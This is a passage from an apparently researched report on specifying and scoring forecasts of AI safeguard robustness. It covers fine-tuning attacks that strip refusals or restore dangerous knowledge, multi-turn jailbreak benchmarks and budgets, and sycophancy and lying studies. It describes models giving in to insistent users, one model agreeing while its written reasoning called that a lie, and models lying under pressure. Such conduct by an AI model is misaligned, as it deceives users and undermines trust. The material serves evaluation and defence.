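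Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary collections of instructions, the kind people use to make a model more helpful. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training and doesn't retest the model's safety. A prediction that a model "will keep refusing after customers fine-tune it" could therefore fail without any attacker.

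These figures describe the models and screening of 2023, so they can't be used to score a prediction about a service a company runs today.

### What a retraining budget must fix

Researchers usually measure fine-tuning in steps. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a model's resistance as the number of steps an attack needs:

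τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps, L measures how badly the model still performs the attacker's task, and ε is the value of L that would satisfy the attacker. E is the average over the random choices made in training. If the attack never reaches ε, τ is infinite. The definition applies only to a fixed attack protocol, which specifies the weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the size of the adjustments and how the attacker draws the examples. Because τ depends on the protocol as well as the model, a number of steps means little without the protocol.

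For a prediction, the retraining budget has to fix at least these quantities:

- Examples: how many the attacker may use, and whether they are harmful, harmless or a mixture.
- Steps and tokens: how often the attacker may adjust the weights, and how much text the model may process in total.
- Computing cost: what all the training may cost, including runs that fail.
- Search: how many times the attacker may start again, and which training settings may change between runs.
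- Other alterations: whether the attacker may also edit the weights directly or manipulate the model's internal activity.
- Remaining safeguards: whether filters and monitoring stay in place, and whether the attacker may give the altered model documents or a search tool.

Suppose a developer announces that a model "resists 1,000 steps". That could mean training on 1,000 examples, at one per step, or 64,000, at 64 per step. The developer may also have run the attack only once. If each run has a 10% chance of removing the safeguard, a single test will miss the weakness nine times out of ten, while an attacker who makes 20 runs has an 88% chance of success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so 20 runs at $30 each would cost $600.

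### The 5,000-step claim and its re-evaluation

In 2024, most safeguards failed after a handful of fine-tuning steps. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones will fail. They claimed that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

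The researchers described an attacker who has full access to the weights and a budget of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 training steps, but who won't use a significant fraction of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. They tried up to 28 versions of fine-tuning, most of them with 500 steps, and ran each three times.

The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. With TAR, it got 28.1% right before any attack and an average of 35.2% after the attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

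Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the attacks on a model that the TAR team had released, using that team's code. They kept to 1,000 steps, well within the claimed limit. In the original tests, two had failed completely and the third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. The new team ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance events in training such as the order of the examples. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs scored above 60%.

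| | Original test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | mostly 500, up to 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs of each attack | 3 | 5 |
| Figure that decides the verdict | average over runs and attacks | best run |
| Biosecurity score after the attack | 35.2% | above 60% |

The scores in the original paper fell within the range the re-evaluation found. The verdict changed mainly because one team reported averages and the other reported the best run. An average of 45% could come from three runs that all scored 45%, or from one that scored 65% and two that scored 35%. The attacker succeeds only in the second case, since they can keep the best copy and delete the others.

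Averaging over different attacks has the same effect. Both teams found that a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute defeats TAR, but it accounted for two of the 28 attacks. If 26 attacks leave a model at 30% and two bring it to 65%, the average is 32.5%, which looks like a successful defence. A forecaster could have correctly predicted an average below 40% for TAR while wrongly predicting that no attack of 1,000 steps would reach 60%.

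Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR held up less well against the method that needs fewer resources, and suggested that later work could fix this. But they called a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety remains "high" across a "broad range" of strong attacks, and gave no number for either. Without those numbers, their results could support or refute the claim that TAR is tamper-resistant.

Qi, Wei and colleagues compare such claims with the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is still correct if a thief with a week and better tools could open the safe.

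The re-evaluation also used a training schedule that the TAR team had not tried, which restored most of the biosecurity knowledge much more consistently than the original attacks. Training on text that TAR was supposed to leave the model able to use also restored most of it. That text should have taught the model nothing dangerous, so the knowledge had apparently been in the weights all along. An earlier version of the TAR model scored above 45% without any retraining when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and read its full answers. A prediction that this version would score below 40% against an attacker limited to zero training steps would therefore have failed.

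### Later tests of similar defences

RepNoise, a slightly older defence, scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that the result depends heavily on the random seed. The defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed, but the same attack broke it after a single pass with another.

The choice of seed can decide which of two defences looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON, on a scale where lower scores mean less harmful answers. In one test RepNoise scored 15.7 with the first seed, 44.4 with the second and 36.9 with the third, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise did better with the first seed and worse with the other two. A forecast that RepNoise would do better would have been right or wrong depending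 on the seed, even though the model, the attack and the number of passes through the data were the same.

Training settings matter as much as seeds. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested how often models with various defences answered harmful requests after fine-tuning. Against a defence called Booster, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on average with one choice of settings and 70.7% with another. Attacks of 2,000 steps succeeded about 83% to 85% of the time on average against several variants of TAR. These attacks targeted refusals, so they don't directly refute the 2024 claim about dangerous knowledge. TAR had done little for refusals even in the original tests, where jailbreaks after fine-tuning succeeded 63.9% of the time against it and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

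*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the re-evaluation from two defences to six and argues that such defences erode as training continues. Its explanation is that the attacker alone decides how long to train. A defender can choose the number of training steps in a test but cannot make a real attacker stop there.

Attackers may not need to train the model at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to attack models defended against harmful fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences are built on the assumption that an attacker has to add harmful knowledge to the model, but the original model often contains it already. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete measure, since people who run a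 model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A prediction that a model "resists tampering" therefore covers far more than a prediction that it resists fine-tuning, and most published tests support only the narrower one.

A shared test would at least make the defences comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) criticises studies for using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks and runs them on 21 models. A forecaster could name such a set in advance instead of writing a new protocol, though a fixed set leaves out attacks designed later against a particular defence.

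### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

If training on harmless text can bring hidden knowledge back, a developer might do better never to teach the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

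They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted these attacks, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. This claim is easier to assess than TAR's because the amount of fine-tuning is reported in tokens as well as steps. If the longest attack reached both limits, each step covered about 30,000 tokens.

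The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token, so the attack needed about 12 million trillion operations, which a single A100 chip could do in about a day. At a dollar an hour, that would cost around $30. Resisting 10,000 steps is a large advance on resisting a few dozen, but it doesn't show that a filtered model would resist someone willing to spend $10,000.

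The result also depends on what the attacker may do besides fine-tuning. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was provided, for instance in search results, and none of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The study therefore supports the prediction that the model will not acquire dangerous biology knowledge within 10,000 steps, but contradicts the prediction that nobody will get dangerous biology help from the model within 10,000 steps.

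Leaving material out of the training data offers no general guarantee either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* makes this point by distinguishing how much a model's weights reveal about some data from how fast an attacker can train the model on that data. Filtering would presumably do little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing insults.

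### OpenAI's well-funded attacker

OpenAI specified a much richer attacker before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have trained a model of this quality from scratch. The researchers played this role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods to fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

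Retraining gpt-oss cut its rate of refusal on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Any prediction that it would keep refusing was therefore wrong for an attacker able to do this retraining. Earlier research on other open models suggests that a far smaller budget would have been enough.

OpenAI had instead asked how dangerous the model could become once its refusals were gone. It compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" capability under its safety rules. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two performed about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the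 company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject.

The same experiment refutes "gpt-oss will refuse" and supports "gpt-oss will not reach High capability, even after expensive fine-tuning". Jailbreaks are less of a threat to the second prediction, because it already assumes the attacker has removed the refusals. But outsiders can't easily check it, because Wallace and colleagues published only high-level details of the training, to avoid helping attackers, and did not release the altered model. They also worked mostly with one family of training methods, so another method could in principle have achieved more.

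The study's evidence on filtering seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, and found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. One likely explanation is that halving some of the material leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such material. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in size and ability, so neither result settles what strict filtering would do for a leading model.

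According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Forecasters therefore have no published starting point for most other leading open-weight models.

### When nobody can repair the model

A provider that hosts its own model can repair a weakness within days, so a prediction about a month of attacks covers a realistic danger. A provider can't repair weights that people have already downloaded, so attackers' work on them accumulates. If attackers find a way to remove a safeguard once per 10,000 hours of work on average, the safeguard has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 hours but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000. Hobbyists and researchers around the world could together spend that many hours on a popular model, and the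 first to succeed can publish the altered copy. A prediction that nobody will ever remove an open-weight model's refusals is therefore almost certain to fail.

A prediction that limits the attacker's budget can still hold. In one respect it is easier to check than a prediction about a hosted model, because the released weights never change and another team can repeat the test on the same model years later. But the tools will have changed by then, so the prediction again needs a cut-off date for the methods and prices available to the attacker.

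A developer can also predict the cost of removing a safeguard as a share of the cost of training a similar model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest such a limit when they exclude attackers who could afford to train their own model. Once removing the safeguard costs as much as training a new model, the release has saved the attacker little. No published test has come close to that point. Even the tests in *Deep Ignorance* stopped at about 0.05% of the number of tokens used in the original training.

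The last option is to assume that every safeguard will fail and predict how much the altered model adds to what attackers could already get elsewhere. OpenAI did this when it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On three of its four biology tests, the altered model scored about the same as the best rival or slightly higher, and on the fourth it was clearly ahead. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because the researchers did not fine-tune its rivals. Such a prediction needs a date and a list of rival models. It can hold even if the model stops refusing entirely, but a prediction that sets a fixed ceiling, such as "below o3", can still prove wrong later if someone trains the same weights with better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

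## Pressure over a long conversation

An attacker who can't retrain a model can still choose what it reads before the decisive request. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its reply at turn t is

r(t) = M(q(t) | H(t − 1))

where q(t) is the user's latest message and H(t − 1) is everything written before it. The same request can get a refusal as an opening message and an answer as the twelfth. A single-message test leaves H empty, so it can't settle a prediction about conversations, in which an attacker can respond to a refusal, build up a harmless-looking context, or give up and start again.

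Miah and colleagues point out that filters checking each message separately have the same weakness. By tracking the whole conversation, their TRACE model cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, although it had been trained on examples of five of them. Models also fail late in conversations where nobody is attempting a jailbreak. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether models flatter users or agree with their mistakes, and found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

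### Turns, restarts and branches

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. A restart begins a new conversation, with H empty again. A branch goes back to an earlier point in a conversation, discards what came after it and continues differently. In the shortest branch, the user replaces a refused message with a new version, which removes the refusal from the history. Only some interfaces let users edit earlier replies, so whoever specifies the attacker has to state whether branches are allowed.

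People can disagree about what counts as a turn. Pulipaka and colleagues describe their conversations as ten turns long because they count the user's five messages and the model's five replies separately. By the definition above, these conversations have five turns.

Each reply counts as one attempt, so 50 attempts could mean one conversation of 50 turns or ten conversations of five. Let h(t) be the chance of a break at turn t if there has been none before. A conversation of T turns then contains a break with probability

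1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

If h is the same at every turn and the conversations are independent, this is the attempts formula, and it doesn't matter how the turns are divided among conversations. But suppose h is zero for the first ten turns and 5% at every later one. One conversation of 50 turns then has an 87% chance of a break, while ten conversations of five turns have no chance. Now suppose instead that one opening in five leads to a break within five turns, and after any other opening the model keeps refusing. The long conversation then has a 20% chance of a break, while the ten short ones have an 89% chance of at least one.

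There is evidence that pressure can build up as in the first example. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who is sure of something false and argues about it for up to 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the falsehood on 51 of 100 questions within five turns and on 93 within ten. Two independent five-turn conversations per question could have reached 76% at most, because 1 − 0.49² = 0.76. For this model, a test with many short conversations would badly underestimate the effect of a single longer conversation.

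### Limits on multi-turn jailbreaks

Defences that resist single messages can fail over a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B. Up to three red-teamers independently tried each harmful request, with at most 30 minutes each and no limit on turns. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a defence whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. On the other three defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

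Over 91% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. But the study changed two things at once, replacing programs with people and single messages with conversations. It didn't test the same people with single messages, so the results don't show how much of the people's advantage over the programs came from the extra turns. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of success rates.

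Later automated attacks can hold conversations. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The ample budget allowed 50 exchanges with the tested model per request and let each attack restart or retry largely as its inventors intended. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Both capped each conversation at five turns, so the ample budget allowed more conversations and retries but not longer conversations. One attack, XTeaming, could use its 50 exchanges to try ten plans of five turns each.

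The table shows the success rates on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, and the average change across all four models tested.

| Attack | GPT-5, ample budget | GPT-5, limited budget | Average change on four models (points) | GPT-5, limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | −20 | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | −4 | 7.6% |
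| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −23 | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | −29 | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +1 | 18.3% |

The tighter limit most reduced the success rates of attacks that rely on abandoning a failed conversation and trying another. It did not reduce the success rate of Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose by five points, presumably by chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

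Zhang and colleagues conclude that a success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do, and that comparisons should fix both the budget and the judge. With both fixed, the ranking on GPT-5 changes almost completely. Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Suppose a forecaster had predicted that each multi-turn attack would succeed on fewer than half of the requests on GPT-5. With the ample budget and the attacks' own judges, the prediction would have been wrong for three of the five attacks. Under the stricter fixed conditions, it would have been right for all five.

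Limiting the number of strategies does not replace a limit on restarts, because an attacker can repeat one strategy and rely on chance to vary the messages. Zhang and colleagues compared such an attacker with one that drew up a different plan for each conversation, and after 15 runs the two had succeeded on about the same number of requests. The choice of attack still matters when the limits are equal. With 20 exchanges and no restarts, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and XTeaming on 3.1%.

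### Lying under pressure

Predicting that a model will stay honest raises another problem, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. To tell them apart, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first find out what the model "believes", meaning the answer it gives consistently without pressure to answer differently. They ask a neutral factual question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two related questions. In a separate prompt, they give the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to write a press statement for which the truth would be inconvenient.

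The test counts a statement made under pressure as a lie when it contradicts the model's belief. A model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate but not dishonest. If its answers to the neutral questions conflict, it has no clear belief, so the test can't count it as lying. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie either.

On 1,500 examples, the share of lies among well-known models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. These models are long out of date, but their results show a scoring problem that remains. The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, yet no model in the published comparison openly stated its belief under pressure in more than 46% of cases. A prediction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would "be honest in most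 cases" would therefore be right by the honesty score but wrong if honesty meant openly stating its belief.

MASK applies most of its pressure in a single prompt, so the benchmark shows whether a model lies but not how long it would stay honest if someone kept pressuring it.

### Counting the turns before a model gives in

In a long conversation, the adversary may be an ordinary user who is wrong and keeps insisting. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with such a user at the expense of the truth. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which measures how long a model keeps its position over five turns. Its "turn of flip" is in practice the average number of replies a model gives before one departs from the expected position, so a model that never gives way scores 5. A second measure, the "number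 of flips", counts how often the model changes sides.

The benchmark has three parts. In the debates, the model defends an assigned side of a controversial question while the user sends the same sentence of disagreement four times, without giving a reason. In the other two parts, the user asks questions that take a stereotype or a false fact for granted, then defends it in follow-up messages sent in a fixed order. GPT-4o held out for an average of 4.67 replies in the debates, 2.92 on false facts and only 1.23 on stereotypes. A prediction that it would "hold its position for at least three turns" would have been right only about the debates.

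An average of this kind also depends on where the test stops. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, gave in on false facts after an average of 4.6 turns when they cut the conversations off at five, and 14.7 when they let them run to 25. Conversations in which the model held out are censored, and the average treats them as if the model had given in at the last turn. The share of questions on which the model has given in by a stated turn avoids this problem:

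| Model | False facts: by turn 5 | by turn 10 | by turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | by turn 10 | by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed none of the 100 stereotypes within five turns but 20 of them within 25 turns. The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model that the model did not answer correctly even before anyone disagreed with it. A forecaster interested in the effect of pressure would leave those questions out.

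The judge counted a model as giving in only if it asserted the false claim as a general truth, in its own voice and without conditions. This standard was strict enough to exclude a case in which a model avoided endorsing a stereotype about the people of a country but advised a traveller to act as if all of them were out to get him. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models tested, which could have biased its own result. A person who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

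### What "the same pressure" means

Two laboratories that both test a model against "a user who insists for five turns" can get very different results if one uses a script and the other uses a language model as the user. When Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on false facts, it gave in within five turns on 20% of questions with SYCON-Bench's fixed messages, and on 50% when their simulated user wrote its own. A prediction that the model would give in on less than a third of questions would have been right in the first test and wrong in the second.

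A script sends every model the same words, which makes a test easy to repeat. But the words don't adapt to the replies, so they may argue against something the model never said. A simulated user can respond to the model's replies, but the pressure then depends on which model plays the user. When Tang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, DeepSeek's rate after 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%. Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy rates barely changed across three simulators, probably because their simulator follows a plan written in advance, whereas the one in *SPINE* has to find its own arguments.

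People are the most realistic adversaries and the hardest to reproduce, since they get tired or bored and differ in how rude they are willing to be. Simulations can't show how often real users push this hard. Few people would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights work, and Pulipaka and colleagues criticise *SPINE* for resembling a continuous cross-examination. Their own scenarios are more lifelike but deliberately difficult. They built each one twice and, where they could, kept a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, so their failure rates shouldn't be read as rates for everyday use.

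A forecaster can fix the pressure by naming either a published script or the simulator's exact version and the instructions that define its persona. In *SPINE*, for instance, the simulated user must never concede or pretend to agree, and must make a new argument every turn in one colloquial sentence. The prediction also needs to specify the number of turns, the number of restarts and what is at stake for the user. Stakes may matter less than one would expect, since Pulipaka and colleagues varied them from trivial to irreversible consequences, along with the user's persistence, and found little difference in how often models failed.

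The rules need to cover which false statements the user and the model may each make. The user might be allowed to falsely claim a medical degree or invent a study, and either could make it more reasonable for the model to give way. The model might be allowed to say false things in a story or while playing a role, so MASK leaves out obviously fictional settings and uses situations where a false statement could plausibly deceive someone.

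The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, is part of M in the general form and can change the result as much as the pressure does. In *FIGS*, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios with an ordinary system prompt and 3.1% with one that told it to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the second prompt also made Gemini worse in a way that a prediction covering only steadiness would leave out. Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings in 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%.

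### Giving in or changing one's mind

It may be unfair to count every change of position as a failure, because that would reward stubborn models that never yield to an argument. In SYCON-Bench, the fourth message about each stereotype cites outside evidence such as a study or a statistic, so a model that becomes less certain at that point may be responding sensibly. The debates avoid this problem because the user gives no reasons. But they concern open questions, so a model that softens its view has disobeyed an instruction without necessarily saying anything false.

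The results of *SPINE* are harder to explain as proper revision, although its simulated user offers a new argument every turn. The user's claims are false, and nearly all the tactics available to it are recognised fallacies. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain contradiction. If the models had been weighing reasons, emotional appeals should not have worked best. This is only a correlation, however, because the user chose its tactics as the conversation developed.

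Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and kept to this until turn 12. It then agreed with the user, although in its written reasoning it described agreeing as a lie. When the models gave in on false facts, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for DeepSeek and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. If the written reasoning is a reliable guide, Sonnet 5 might have been genuinely persuaded in up to half of its cases.

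A forecaster can meet the objection by defining a break as a change of position without new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues do this with two rules. In their example, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Under the first rule, the model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the leader only demands support. Under the second, it should change its view if the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. With the ordinary system prompt, the eight models broke the first rule in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, and none broke the second. Giving in to pressure was therefore common even among models that updated correctly, though the second rule can't show which model is best at updating because none of them broke it.

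To apply the definition, the forecaster must write down the correct position before the test, along with the kinds of fact that would justify abandoning it. The user's messages must not contain those facts. MASK similarly excludes any prompt that claims new evidence. An invented study is a borderline case, because the model usually can't check it. A forecaster could ban such claims or let the model agree conditionally. If conditional agreement is allowed, "If that study is right, I was wrong" would not count as a break, but adopting the false claim outright would.

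A user's insistence can be weak evidence when they know more than the model, for example about their own symptoms or workplace. The definition therefore works best for public facts that the user has no special way of knowing.

A tester can also ask the model again once the pressure is gone. The model should keep its new answer if its belief has changed, but may return to the old one if it only gave in. Ren and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-4o, asking it afterwards whether its earlier statements were true. Its answers matched their classification of the statements as honest or lying in 83.6% of cases.

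## Ratings, forecasts and rules that state the attacker's effort

Anyone with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so safe testers state both in advance. UL (2009), the American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, lists ten classes of burglary-resistant safe, and each class name describes the attack. TL means that the attackers use tools, TRTL adds cutting torches and TXTL adds explosives. The number is how many minutes the safe must resist the attack. The suffix X6 means that the testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. A plain TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face, so it would still be correct if a burglar cut through the back of the safe in ten minutes.

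According to the safe dealer Safe and Vault Store, engineers testing a safe for the TL-30X6 class receive its blueprints and look for weaknesses before the attack starts. They may use picking tools, drills, grinding points, abrasive wheels and power saws. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the safe. The 30-minute clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a burglar who stops to change drills or listen for footsteps would need much longer.

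Preparation does not count towards the attacker's effort under these rules. The $330 cost of the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers similarly leaves out the months of development.

Safe ratings also benefit from the fact that a burglar who has opened one safe still has to spend half an hour drilling the next. This doesn't hold for jailbreaks, because someone who has found a universal jailbreak can send it to a thousand people. Like a safe rating, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lists the attackers' techniques.

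### Cryptography: a limit on every attacker

A safe rating reports how one team fared. Cryptographers try to limit what any attacker could achieve, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed an approach called concrete security, which puts numbers on that limit. An encryption scheme meets the standard for a computing budget t, a number of queries q and a probability ε if

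P(attacker A succeeds) ≤ ε for every A that uses at most t steps of computing and q queries

The simplest attack is to guess the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who tries t of them succeeds with probability t / 2^128. Even 2^80 guesses, about a trillion trillion, give a chance of one in 280 trillion.

The number of queries an attacker makes can matter more than the amount of computing they do. Some older ciphers encrypt text in blocks of 64 bits, and in a common way of using them, an attacker learns something about the text when two encrypted blocks are identical. The chance of this after q blocks is at most about q² / 2^65. This upper limit is about one in 34 million after eight megabytes of text and one half after 34 gigabytes. The cipher is therefore safe for a short message but unsafe on a busy server that never changes its key. Operators can use the formula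 to limit how much text they encrypt under one key, without having to settle whether the cipher is "secure" in general.

Cryptographers can make a claim about every attacker because a proof supports it. The proof shows that anyone who broke the scheme within the budget could use the same method to break the underlying cipher with only slightly more computation. It assumes that the cipher itself is secure, which cryptographers believe because many capable people have tried for decades to break it and failed.

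No comparable proof links jailbreaking a language model to a problem that people have long failed to solve. Forecasters can still state a budget and a probability, as in a concrete security claim, but their forecast has to be about a particular team or a described population of attackers, not every attacker.

### Common Criteria: points for effort

Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories certify products such as smart cards and firewalls. When a laboratory finds an attack that works, it must decide whether the attackers the product is meant to withstand could carry it out. To decide, it gives the attack points for five kinds of effort and adds them up. The table uses the points from version 3.1 of the evaluation manual to score two invented attacks on the same product.

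| Kind of effort | Range of points | Proficient attacker, three weeks | Expert, five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 0 | 0 |
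| Total | | 11 | 11 |

A total below 10 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and above 24 as beyond high. Both attacks score 11, so an attacker with enhanced-basic potential could carry out either. The product still passes if the manufacturer claimed resistance only to basic attackers, but fails if it claimed resistance to enhanced-basic attackers. The laboratory can therefore decide whether a single break fails the product by comparing the break's score with the level the manufacturer chose beforehand.

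Moving from a proficient attacker to an expert adds three points, as does moving from a week of work to a month, so the scale treats the two increases as equal. Nobody measured that equivalence, and there is no reason to think it holds for every product. It works because the laboratories and certification bodies have agreed to use it. Like Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, the total doesn't show a forecaster which kind of effort an attack takes.

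The scale is also too coarse for current jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks would both score zero for time because both took less than a day. Needing an expert adds six points, so even the seven-hour jailbreak would be in the lowest band unless it also required inside knowledge or special equipment. A version for language models would need to distinguish minutes from hours and be revised as safeguards improved.

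### A scored forecast about images under attack

The closest precedent for scoring a forecast about an AI system under attack comes from image recognition. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast AI progress, commissioning the forecasters through the prediction platform Hypermind (*ai forecasting two years in*). For one question, they predicted how accurately the best program would classify pictures by 30 June 2022 if an attacker could alter each one slightly. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, such as frogs and lorries.

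The permitted change was small and exact. A computer stores each colour value in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the attacker could move each number up or down by at most 8. A program f classifies a picture x robustly if

f(x + δ) = the correct category, for every change δ that stays within the limit

and its robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which this is true. The forecasters predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. Progress was thus a little slower than they had expected, while progress on the contest's two language benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of exam questions, was much faster. The deadline mattered greatly for the mathematics question, because the best result came out on the very day the forecasts closed. One day earlier, the same forecasts would have scored quite differently.

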